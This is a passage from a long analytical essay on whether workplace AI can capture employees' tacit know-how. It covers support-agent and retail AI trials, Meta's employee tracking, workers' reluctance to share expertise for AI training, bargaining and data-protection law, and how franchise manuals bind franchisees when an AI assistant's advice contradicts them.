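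A study of telephone agents gives another reason for caution. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) followed 147 agents at a large European financial company, where trainers had coached each agent using three recorded calls. In 2023 the trainers of two of the five teams began to receive an AI analysis of every call, which labelled the topics, the time on hold and good or bad ways of speaking. The agents never used the AI themselves, and the company had defined all the labels in advance. Calls became about 10 percent shorter, with gains of 17 percent for newer agents and 7 percent for more experienced ones.

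Only two teams used the new reports, so something else about those teams could explain part of the result. But newcomers again gained most, even though people had defined good practice in words and other people had explained it. Newcomers may have more room to improve with any kind of help, so a large gain for them doesn't by itself show that a model has captured tacit knowledge.

### When the suggestions stop

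The support assistant sometimes broke down, as on 10 September 2020, when an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could take. These outages let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents managed without it. Agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster during outages than before they first got it. The gain was small after one month of use and much larger after three. Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the beginning improved, but those who had mostly ignored them did not.

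The improvement during outages is the best evidence in the study that agents learned something. An agent who tries a suggestion, such as recapping the conversation before going on, sees how the customer reacts and can do it again without the assistant. Oddly, though, chats were 10 to 15 percent shorter when the assistant was working, and the improvement was even larger during outages. Outages were rare, and customers may have had simpler problems on those days. The researchers could also measure only speed during outages, because they didn't know which of those chats ended with a solution. And agents who follow advice closely might have learned fastest anyway.

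Experiments outside the workplace have produced less reassuring results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, describes one with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor got 48 percent better grades in practice, but scored 17 percent lower than other students in an exam without it. In another, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50 percent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it. According to the review, people may do badly straight after losing a tool partly because they are less motivated or haven't adjusted, and there is little evidence on how long the effect lasts.

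*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. People solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask an AI for help. Scores rose by 1.95 for people without AI and by 1.32 for those with cheap help, but a difference of that size would occur fairly often by chance.

In other studies, learners kept some of their gains after the AI was removed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study a new topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. The students with AI did better on a test taken without it, and part of their lead remained a week later. The lead lasted for those who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations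 may have been more interested in the topic. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with 1,174 adults, also found that some gains carried over after AI was removed, with no sign of harm in the short run.

Support agents probably had better conditions for learning than the high-school students did. The agents followed only 38 percent of suggestions on average, so they must often have compared the machine's answer with their own, and the customer's next message showed whether the reply had worked. A student who copies a solution gets no such response until the exam. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that finished work doesn't show whether the learner practised, so a manager can't easily tell whether a newcomer is weighing the AI's suggestions or copying them. Data from workplace AI tools don't show who is learning either, and they come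 mostly from people who are already skilled, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026).

The Polish endoscopists may have lost a skill they already had, while the risk for newcomers is that they fail to acquire one. The evidence for that loss is also disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections to the study, including that it covered only nineteen doctors and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

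How much this matters to a firm depends on why it wants skilled people. If support agents can't work without the assistant, the firm has a few slow hours whenever the system fails, but it could have a problem every day if it relies on them to notice when the assistant is wrong.

### A larger trial at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomized trial of a similar tool. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* on 5,940 agents who dealt with returns, refunds and other problems on its Taobao site, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant, trained on past service chats and order details, that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

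Agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter overall. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points out of 5. These effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. The researchers estimate that using a suggestion cut the time to identify the problem by 27.6 percent and raised ratings by 0.18 points.

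Customers still came back with the same problem after almost four chats in ten, as often as without the assistant. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's standard procedures still determined what an agent could offer. The assistant could help a newcomer see sooner that a customer wanted a late refund and respond kindly, but neither could approve a refund that the rules did not allow.

The weakest newcomers again gained most. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the top fifth, and slightly more of their customers had to return. If the five groups counted equally, their average effect would be about 0.16 points, nearly four times the effect for all agents. The lowest-rated agents must therefore have contributed relatively few days of ratings, which also makes the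 estimates for that group less reliable.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' way of working. Agents often handled several chats at once, and when the top group used suggestions, they spent more time in other chats and took 9 percent longer to reply. The increase in time in other chats was only marginally significant, but the slower replies fit the explanation. Since everyone in the trial was fairly new, a firm can't avoid this harm by giving such a tool only to recent recruits.

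### Newcomers in other kinds of work

Customer support suits this kind of AI unusually well. Chat software records every word the agent and the customer exchange, a chat ends within the hour, and the company already counts how many problems each agent solves. The software company's products were also fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on old chats could teach outdated practices where products change quickly.

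In other jobs, newcomers have not always gained the most from AI. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, randomly gave some of nearly 6,000 shoppers an AI tool that helped them find products in the store. Shoppers with the tool picked items 3.3 percent faster on average and had fewer refunds, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026). Less experienced shoppers relied on the tool more but did not consistently do better, while experienced shoppers were better at combining its advice with their own judgement on complicated orders.

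A tool can also make a newcomer's job harder by taking over the easy part. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes a telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot dealt with customers first and filtered out those who weren't interested. Skilled salespeople made good use of the time this saved, but less skilled salespeople took longer over each customer because only the difficult customers were left. The experiment was small, with 40 salespeople, but the same problem is likely wherever AI handles routine cases and passes on the rest.

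At IG Group, a trading company, researchers gave 78 employees writing tasks, some outside their usual jobs. Rand (2026) reports in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* that AI helped marketing specialists and software developers take on unfamiliar work, but they still did not perform like the people who normally did it.

Studies of software developers have had mixed results. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews trials at three firms in which 4,867 developers completed about 26 percent more tasks with AI, and novices gained most. It also describes a 2025 trial in which experienced developers working on large, established programs were about 19 percent slower with AI, though they believed they were faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then. The trials are also weak evidence on whether AI can pass on colleagues' know-how, because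 general coding assistants learn mostly from public code. They can show a new programmer how to write a test, but they can't explain why her employer's billing system has two customer databases.

Stray and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, studied people looking for defects in software requirements, the documents that set out what a program must do. Help from a language model seems to have made novices less likely to find defects, and it saved no time. The researchers suspect that plausible suggestions led people to engage less with the document, and they advise firms to bring in AI only after a person has searched for defects.

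Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in consulting in which GPT-4 improved people's work on tasks within its abilities, especially for the less skilled, but could make their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that among 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI developed product ideas as good as those of pairs without it. This suggests that AI can supply some of what a colleague would, but the experiment was not about newcomers or a model trained on the work of the company's own experts.

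Nobody seems to have published a comparable field experiment in factories or maintenance. PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* describes a Google study in which mechanics and technicians photographed faults and asked AI for help, but counting users doesn't show whether AI made their repairs faster.

*Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system much closer to learning from colleagues, which collects knowledge about breakdowns from repair orders. Its developers tested it on 400 artificial orders. Hand-written rules identified the type of failure correctly 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for a language model. One of the model's repeated mistakes was to take the label "preventive" literally and classify worn-out parts as planned maintenance. The comparison used a single prompt with a small open model, and the rules might do worse on orders written by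 real technicians. No technicians have tried the system yet. Even with real orders, it would have less to learn from than the support assistant did, because a support chat contains most of the exchange between agent and customer, while a repair order may contain only "replaced bearing" and omit the noise that led the technician to the bearing.

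## Interviews, surveys and company reports: how firms collect know-how and how workers respond

To learn more than a repair order contains, a firm must either record more of the work or have the technician explain it. By late 2026 firms were doing both, and some employees had begun to object. Most of the evidence comes from leaked memos, executives' explanations and surveys, so it shows what firms collect more clearly than whether they learn much from it.

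### Recording meetings, prompts and keystrokes

AI assistants such as Granola and Otter now take notes in many video meetings. The Harvard Business School AI Institute points out that these notes also record how capable people think through a problem or handle a difficult client, and can become training material. Firms could use them to recover some of the know-how that Antonoglou says they lose on calls. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information.

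Workplace AI tools keep records too. According to Microsoft documents cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), the company's software logs every exchange with the Copilot assistant and copies the prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. These logs are meant for compliance, not for training AI. But an employee's prompts can show how she breaks a problem down, which her finished report usually doesn't.

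Most American firms already have a way to collect traces of their workers' activity. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90 percent of US firms said they monitored their workers in some way, and 55 percent said they monitored the content of communications. Three-quarters collected data through monitoring tools, and 90 percent of those did not let workers opt out.

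Meta, the owner of Facebook, went further in April 2026, when it began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on its American employees' computers to capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta wanted to improve its models at tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Everyone in an office can do these things without thinking, so nobody describes this know-how, though few people would call it expertise.

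One memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work." Another, from chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents do most of the work and people direct and review them. He wanted the agents to see where people felt the need to intervene and do better next time. Such corrections are especially useful records because each pairs an agent's mistake with what a person did instead.

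Meta said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. But it was also planning to lay off 10 percent of its workforce, starting in May, and employees could not opt out at first. Quartz (2026) reports that one employee told the BBC the situation was "very dystopian." Others feared that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, or that Meta would use the data to replace them.

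In June Meta let employees pause its tracking software for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions. By then, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. On 22 June the company halted the collection because anyone at Meta had been able to read sensitive employee data, reportedly including private conversations and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*).

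Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the two months of data it collected.

Firms can also ask staff to write down what they know in skill files for an AI agent. Song and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer guidance on writing these files. They also describe COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a research tool that builds a skill file from one person's workplace materials. Nobody seems to have counted how many employers now require staff to write skill files.

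### Ford's veteran engineers

Some of the people Ford wanted to learn from had already left, which was the opposite of Meta's problem. Kavermann's *Ford turns back to veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality* cites a Bloomberg report that the carmaker had brought back around 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with quality problems. Those problems had cost Ford billions of dollars in recalls and warranty claims.

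The car news site GoAuto says that Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" the 350, so some had never left and others had never worked there. Ford also kept its automated systems, and the veterans help to retrain them as well as mentoring younger engineers. Many people concluded that Ford had replaced its engineers with AI and then had to rehire them, which is only partly right.

Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, gave the company's explanation in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. He says AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it" and that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Some of them left before Ford could use their experience in the automated systems.

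Reports differ on one important word in Poon's statement. In one version, Ford had thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and "adjusting" its design requirements. GoAuto has "ingesting", which makes more sense. If GoAuto is right, Ford gave the AI its written requirements and expected that to be enough. But written requirements can omit what engineers remember. For example, a requirement might specify how much force a door hinge must withstand without mentioning that a similar hinge rusted on two earlier models.

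This is weak evidence that written descriptions leave out know-how that an AI needs. It comes from executives explaining their own company's mistake, and they don't say whether the veterans retrain the systems by labelling faults, writing new rules or doing something else. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* adds that the veterans now lead mandatory quality reviews during development. Those reviews could improve Ford's cars even if the AI learned nothing from them.

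### Whether professionals will share a skill file

In Song and colleagues' experiment, a language model drafted skill files from professionals' work. The main aim was to find out whether those professionals would let others use the files. The participants had degrees and full-time jobs in management, sales, human resources or marketing. They took part online in June and July 2026 and received $10 for about an hour.

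The tasks required some judgement. People in human resources had to respond to an employee who complained privately about a manager and asked them not to file the complaint. Managers had to rate an employee whose poor results were partly due to the managers' own staffing decisions. The model turned the participants' answers, including their conversations with simulated coworkers, into lists of facts, procedures and conditions.

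The researchers then asked each participant to imagine that the employer wanted to put this material in a shared repository. They told 30 people, chosen at random, that AI systems would reuse it, and the other 31 that human professionals would. Twenty-three of the 30 agreed to let AI use their material, compared with 30 of the 31 asked to share it with people. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.026), although it depends on only a handful of refusals.

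Five people in the AI group and one in the other group said they feared they would be training their replacement. The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, rating this 4.1 out of 7 on average, against 3.1 in the other group. People sharing with other professionals more often mentioned the pleasure of helping, and one saw "no reason to gatekeep my sales tactics." Some in the AI group felt the same way. One was happy to contribute because the AI tools they used at work relied on other people's contributions.

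Participants in both groups worried that someone would apply their advice out of context. Among those who agreed to share, nearly nine in ten released their finished work, but only about two-thirds released their conversations, regardless of who would use them. This is a problem for a firm that hopes to learn from conversations what its documents leave out.

The AI group said they would be more willing to share if they received credit and could correct, restrict or withdraw their material later. The researchers compared 13 ratings between the groups and found four significant differences, but only the difference for credit remains significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Several participants preferred to stay anonymous, so credit need not mean a public name. The Xerox technicians wanted their names on their tips, but a tip about a copier is less likely to embarrass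 anyone than an account of an employee's complaint.

The experiment did not measure know-how that participants could not put into words. They made few changes to the model's drafts, which suggests the drafts were faithful to what they had said. But someone checking a draft may not notice that it leaves out something she does without thinking. One participant thought the extracted skill would work for simple conversations but not for anything that required interpreting nuance. Researchers could look for such gaps by giving the files to newcomers and seeing where they went wrong, much as Cho and colleagues did with their guides for tutors.

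### How much know-how firms have not recorded

Cullen and colleagues, a group of academic economists, surveyed 1,039 full-time American workers in early 2025. They asked about knowledge that was missing from the employer's documents and training materials and that the employer might lose if the worker left. More than 80 percent said they had "some" or "a lot" of such knowledge about dealing with clients, communicating, managing projects or analysing data. In each of these areas, at least 40 percent said they had a lot.

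These figures are probably too high for the workforce as a whole. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and 72 percent of them managed somebody. People may also enjoy thinking that their employer would struggle without them.

The survey also can't distinguish knowledge that can't be written down from knowledge that could be but hasn't been. Some of what employees know is already in writing. About 59 percent of participants had useful work information in personal emails or chats, and 60 percent had some in their personal AI prompt history. A firm could use this material without solving Polanyi's problem, but it would need the employee's permission to get it.

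The researchers tested whether people would share less if they knew about AI training. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that AI can learn these tasks from records of people doing them. That group was less willing to document their work, record a demonstration or accept more monitoring, and an index of unwillingness to share rose by 35 percent. They also seemed more inclined to work slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that increase could have been due to chance.

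News such as the Meta dispute has probably made more workers aware of AI training since then. If so, employees who are told nothing about it today would share less readily than the 2025 comparison group, who were also told nothing.

### The bargaining problem

Cullen and colleagues explain this reluctance with a model of bargaining over two periods. In a simplified version, an employee produces $100,000 a year, and she and the firm split equally whatever they gain by working together. Without AI, she earns $50,000 a year. Once the firm has trained an AI on records of her work, her pay next year is

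½ × (*y* − *a*)

where *y* is what she produces and *a* is what the AI could produce if she left. If the AI could do $60,000 worth of her work, keeping her adds only $40,000 and her pay falls to $20,000.

She can protect her pay by hiding what she knows. The firm can't require her know-how in a contract, because it can't see how much she has. Suppose she keeps her best methods out of the records this year. She then produces only $60,000, and an AI trained on those records could do only $10,000 worth of work, so she will earn $45,000 next year. But the firm expects her to hold back, so this year it pays her only $30,000, half of what she produces.

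| | Her pay this year | Her pay next year | Firm's total over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| AI, and she shares unknowingly | $50,000 | $20,000 | $130,000 |
| AI, and she withholds | $30,000 | $45,000 | $85,000 |

With these numbers, withholding leaves both sides worse off than they would be without AI. The firm would gain by promising not to train on her records, if she believed the promise. With other numbers, the firm might still be better off with AI, for example if she could hide very little.

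Seventy percent of workers who saw the video about AI training favoured a different solution, a right to sell their own data, but in the model this can backfire. Suppose two employees know the same things, so the firm needs only one set of records. If one refuses to sell, the firm can use the other's, so neither can charge anything, and each still earns only $20,000 next year. If they bargain together, they can leave the firm with no records by refusing, so each earns $50,000 again, plus a share of whatever the AI adds.

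Cullen and colleagues therefore favour collective ownership, though their model leaves out disputes within the group, which could be serious. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied drew especially on the best agents' chats but helped newcomers most, so the best agents might reasonably ask for more than an equal share of any payment.

A better tool can still give workers a good reason to share their expertise. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that workers may have to choose between withholding their expertise and using tools that improve their immediate performance. A support agent who avoids the AI assistant to protect her methods may look slow beside colleagues who use it. This pressure would be strongest for newcomers, who have the most to gain from the tool and little expertise to withhold.

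### Does the firm need workers to agree?

In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor argues that a firm needs its workers' "consent and active collaboration" to train its own AI. She thinks a modern firm can't just send people to watch workers with stopwatches, as Taylor did. She therefore expects workers whose knowledge is hard to codify to have more leverage, and firms whose staff distrust them to struggle.

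A firm does not need workers' active help to collect their know-how when the work leaves a full record and somebody can tell from that record whether it went well. The support assistant learned from chats that agents had to write anyway, and Meta collected keystrokes for two months while employees petitioned against it.

O'Connor's own examples are different, because Bridgewater needed its investors to settle disputed labels and Ford needed engineers to supply experience that its systems lacked. Even in these cases, a firm needs collaboration more than consent. It can tell an investor that labelling documents is part of her job, whether or not she likes the purpose, but it may not notice if she does it carelessly. If Bridgewater's investors had been as careless as its contractors, the firm would have had nobody better to check their work.

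This gives an expert less leverage if her colleagues could do the labelling instead. An engineer who is the only person to remember an old fault can ask for much more than one of fifty similar support agents. An expert's leverage lasts longer if the practice keeps changing, because the firm will need new examples from her. Once she has helped train a model of a stable practice, she has much less to bargain with.

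### Data protection and works councils

American law mostly leaves the decision to employers. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on monitoring workers and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in broad terms. Cullen and colleagues add that state privacy laws often exclude data created at work, and that the firm owns the copyright in what employees produce as part of their job. Contracts can add protection. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a clause that stops studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars of actors without their consent.

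European law is stricter. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that Meta's programme would probably violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. He also said that Italy explicitly bans electronic monitoring to track productivity, and that German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as when an employer suspects a serious crime. The programme covered only American staff, and no European court has ruled on it.

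The GDPR requires a firm to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but European regulators are reluctant to accept it from employees, who may not feel free to refuse the employer who pays them. A firm is therefore more likely to rely on its "legitimate interests". It must then show that it needs the data and that its employees' interests do not outweigh its own. It must also tell people what the data is for and collect no more than that purpose requires. A firm that records calls to check their quality can't assume that it may also train a model on them.

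So a signed consent form is usually unnecessary in the United States and may not be enough in Europe. Permission can also be hard to withdraw in practice. One participant in Song and colleagues' experiment wanted permission that "can be revoked at any time." A firm can quickly delete a skill file, but it can't easily remove one person's influence from a fine-tuned model's weights and may have to retrain the model without that person's records.

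In Germany, employees can also act through a works council, which they elect to represent them in the firm. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The employer can't introduce the system until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the dispute. A tool that transcribes meetings for AI training would probably fall under this rule.

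A works council is closer to the collective bargaining in Cullen and colleagues' model than an individual right to object is. It could insist that the firm delete recordings after a month or never use them to justify dismissals. But it doesn't own the data, and it generally can't negotiate wages that unions usually set, so it has limited power to win employees a share of the profits. Many smaller workplaces have no council. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* argues that regulation lags behind the technology but workers can still push back if they use their rights together.

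### Stated intentions and actual choices

People who say they would withhold know-how may not do it. Cullen and colleagues tested this by asking participants for permission to use their survey answers to train an AI that takes surveys. Such an AI could compete with them for the work they were doing on Prolific. Most people still agreed, and those who had learned about AI training were only about 3 percent less likely to agree than the others, a marginally significant difference.

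The 3 percent fall is not directly comparable with the 35 percent rise in the index, because the fall is in willingness and the index measures unwillingness. If 90 of every 100 people would normally agree, a 3 percent fall leaves about 87, so refusals rise from 10 to about 13, or by nearly a third. Song and colleagues also asked participants whether they would contribute to a repository they were told was real, and the answers were similar to those about the imaginary employer. In both studies, people's choices roughly matched their stated attitudes.

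But both choices were easier than the ones people face at work. Participants could refuse without annoying a manager, and risked only a little survey income or a file about an invented customer, not their salary. Song and colleagues mention that a 2026 version of *Labor as Capital* adds a field experiment, which is a better way to learn what employees do. A firm could run one by telling some offices a few months before others that it will train AI on their records, then comparing how much staff in the two groups write down.

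## Contracts and regulations: written procedures as obligations

A franchise manual is usually part of the franchisee's contract, so it sets out what he owes the franchisor as well as how to do the work. A café franchisee who ignores it may lose the café. An AI model that teaches the work better than the manual would not automatically replace it as a record of those obligations. Some regulators and customers also require firms to put their procedures in writing.

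### How the manual binds the franchisee

A franchise agreement normally makes the manual part of the contract by referring to it without reproducing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Analysis of contract terms of 14 leading franchise systems* collects examples from 2014. Taco Bell's franchisees had to "faithfully, completely and continuously perform" everything in the manual, and any failure was a material, or serious, breach. The company could end the contract if a franchisee did not fix a breach within 30 days of written notice. Jackson Hewitt, a tax preparation chain, treated the manual's contents as if they were printed in the agreement.

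All 14 contracts let the franchisor inspect the premises, change its standards and terminate franchisees who did not meet them. The Center, a coalition of labour unions, quotes these clauses from the companies' own contracts, but it goes too far in concluding that franchisors could terminate "virtually at will." McDonald's contract allowed termination only after repeated breaches, except for a list of serious failings, and many states restrict termination by law.

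A franchise manual can contain suggestions as well as mandatory procedures, as Subway's did. Under sample wording from the law firm Faegre Drinker, franchisees need not adopt any of the manual's suggestions about employment. Franchisors have good reason to include such wording, because a court may treat a company as the employer of a franchisee's staff if it controls their pay and hours.

### Changing the manual

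Franchise agreements often last for ten or twenty years, so franchisors reserve the right to change the manual while they run. Jazzercise's changes bound franchisees as soon as the company uploaded them to its website. Applebee's promised to use reasonable business judgement and to consider the cost to franchisees when making changes. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, McDonald's (2024) quoted a clause that makes the franchisor's decision about what belongs to the McDonald's System "conclusive."

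Changes of this kind were franchisees' top concern when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on franchising in 2023. According to the FTC's *Risks to Small Business Success in Franchising*, one franchisee had agreed to stay open until 9 pm, and the franchisor then used the manual to extend online orders to 9:30. Another said the franchisor had changed the manual to add a $100,000 damages clause. The FTC did not verify the comments, and people with a grievance are more likely to comment. International Dairy Queen replied that franchisors need this power to keep up with customers, competitors and regulators.

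Few of these disputes have led to reported court decisions. *The Evolution of the Species* (2019) finds that most of the decisions on system-wide changes favoured the franchisor, generally because the contract had expressly reserved the right to make such changes. However, Indiana prohibits agreements that let the franchisor change them substantially without the franchisee's written consent. The FTC's *Staff Guidance on the Unlawfulness of Undisclosed Fees Imposed on Franchisees* says that using the manual to impose a new fee may be an unfair practice if the franchisor did not disclose the fee and include it in the agreement. This staff view does not bind the commission.

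### Proving a breach

To prove a breach, a franchisor has to identify the standard that applied at the time and show that the franchisee fell short of it. In many states it also needs good cause to terminate the franchise. Whiteford's *Enforcing Quality Standards in Hotel Franchise Agreements* explains that a court may restore the franchise and award damages if there is no evidence that the franchisee substantially failed to meet reasonable requirements. Inspectors therefore collect evidence. Dunkin' Donuts' contract let them film the restaurant and take ingredients for testing, and Comfort Inn's hotels had to give them a free room for the night if one was available.

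A federal court in Michigan let 7-Eleven terminate a Detroit-area franchisee who had breached the agreement ten times in two years. Foley & Lardner's *7-Eleven’s Recent Federal Court Victory Illustrates Best Practices When Terminating Franchisees* (2021) lists late cash reports, an unserviced video recorder and failures to meet requirements for cleanliness and stock. A court can check whether a report was late far more easily than whether a franchisee showed poor judgement about which customers to trust.

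These contracts establish duties, but they don't show what happens in the outlets. In Britain, McDonald's can end the franchise of anyone who doesn't fix a breach within seven days of a written demand. Yet the company told the committee that only 12 franchisees it classed as underperforming had left in five years, and it had 192 franchisees in the UK and Ireland. Perhaps nearly all franchisees follow the manual, or perhaps McDonald's tolerates a lot before it acts.

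### What a buyer learns about the manual

In the United States, the FTC's Franchise Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires a franchisor to give a buyer a disclosure document at least 14 days before the buyer signs a binding agreement or pays anything. The document must include the franchise manual's table of contents and the number of pages on each subject and in total. The franchisor can leave these out if it offers to let the buyer view the manual before buying.

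A buyer might therefore learn that a café's manual has 40 pages on baking and two on customer credit without reading them. This protects the franchisor's secrets but gives the buyer little idea of whether the manual is good. The rule doesn't require a manual to cover particular subjects, and the cover of the disclosure document must warn that no government agency has verified the information in it.

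Other parts of the document help a buyer see what he would have to do. One table directs him to the clauses about complying with the manual, and another gives the hours of classroom and on-the-job training in each subject. The franchisor must explain how it issues and modifies any specifications, and disclose whether it will have independent access to data from the outlet's tills and computers. That disclosure could alert a buyer that the franchisor can collect his sales records, but the rule doesn't require the franchisor to say whether it will train AI on them.

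The rule defines writing as anything that can be preserved in tangible form and read, including emails and web pages. A saved reply from an AI assistant would probably qualify. A model's weights can be preserved, but nobody could read them to learn when the café must close.

The FTC has not yet changed these requirements in response to AI. In May 2026 it proposed renewing their paperwork clearance for three years without changes, according to the Federal Register (2026). Its staff estimate that the rule covers about 4,000 franchisors and that an established franchisor spends three hours a year updating its disclosures.

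### Drug factories and ISO 9001

US rules on good manufacturing practice require drug manufacturers to have written procedures for production, which the factory's quality control unit must approve. Staff must follow these procedures, record the work as they do it, and record and justify any deviation. The record for each batch identifies who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it.

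A factory can't test every tablet, because testing usually destroys it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore relies partly on evidence that the factory made the whole batch in the approved way. A master record for each product helps to keep batches uniform, and inspectors can compare what staff did with what they should have done. If a batch later harms patients, the signatures in its records help investigators find out where production went wrong and who was responsible. A drug made in breach of the FDA's manufacturing rules is legally "adulterated" even if tests find nothing wrong with it.

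ISO 9001, an international standard for managing quality, is voluntary, but many customers buy only from suppliers that an independent auditor has certified. The 2008 edition required a quality manual and written procedures for six activities, such as internal audits and the handling of defective products. The 2015 edition dropped both requirements. A firm must now keep the documentation it needs to support its processes and to be confident that staff carried them out as planned. The amount can depend on the firm's size and its staff's competence.

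The 2015 edition also requires a firm to maintain the knowledge it needs and make it available, but not necessarily as written procedures. A bakery might satisfy an auditor without written instructions on how dough should feel, if it had evidence that its baker was competent and its bread met the requirements. An AI assistant might supply some of that knowledge. But the bakery would still have to document its quality objectives and keep records, including the results of its audits and what it did about defective bread.

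This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers both bakeries and law firms. Customers can usually tell when bread is bad, but a patient can't tell whether a tablet contains the right dose.

### When an AI assistant contradicts the manual

Franchisors have begun to give outlets AI assistants that answer questions about procedures. *Practical Application of Artificial Intelligence in a Franchise System* (Salter, Teza and colleagues, 2025) describes an app from Yum!, the owner of KFC and Taco Bell. A restaurant manager can ask it how to set an oven instead of looking in the manual. The paper, by two franchise executives and two lawyers, says the app improves compliance but gives no measurements.

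An assistant that answers from the manual should contradict it only by mistake, for example because someone loaded an old edition, but one trained on what successful outlets do could contradict it even when working as intended. Suppose the café founder's manual forbids selling yesterday's bread, but her assistant, trained on the till records of her 20 most profitable cafés, advises the stranger to sell it at half price before ten in the morning. He follows the advice, and an inspector sees the loaves and reports him.

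Under the usual wording, the franchisee is in breach, because he promised to follow the manual and a suggestion from software doesn't ordinarily amend a contract. Salter and colleagues recommend that the franchise agreement include an AI policy requiring franchisees to review and verify the tool's output. If this franchisee had signed one, the founder could argue that he should have checked the advice against the manual.

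The stranger's best answer is that the founder supplied the assistant, so its advice came from her. Some contracts would help him. Dunkin' Donuts issued its standards in manuals "and in other forms of communication," and Great Clips' franchisees also had to follow emails and training videos. If a franchisor can change a rule by email, he could argue that the founder changed one through her app. He could also argue that she led him to rely on the advice and can't punish him for following it, a defence called estoppel. Her lawyers would look for a clause under which only changes to the manual count.

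A Canadian tribunal dealt with a similar conflict in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, but a page on the airline's website said he could not. The tribunal held the airline responsible and did not accept that he should have checked one part of the website against another. But Moffatt was a consumer making a small claim, whereas the stranger runs a business and has signed a contract that specifies which document to follow.

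Even if the stranger is in breach, the founder could be at fault too. In *Basics Track*, Krug, Couch and Buterick (2026) discuss the duty of good faith alongside the state laws on termination. A court might decide that she violated that duty if she ended his franchise because he had trusted her tool. The dispute would probably not get that far, because under most of these contracts he could stop selling the old bread when he received the notice and keep his café. The dispute would become serious if she relied on this breach as one of several.

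In court, the founder could produce the edition of the manual in force that day, proof that the stranger had access to it, and the inspector's dated photographs. The stranger would need a copy of his conversation with the app. If the app didn't keep one and the founder had since updated the model, he might be unable to get the same answer again, so he would be wise to take a screenshot.

The franchisee could also ask for the records that trained the assistant. They might show that many of the franchisor's best cafés were breaking the same rule. That would be awkward for her if she had punished only him, because some states prohibit franchisors from discriminating unreasonably between franchisees. She could reply that she had never looked at the sales in those records, but she had thought the records reliable enough to train a model on.

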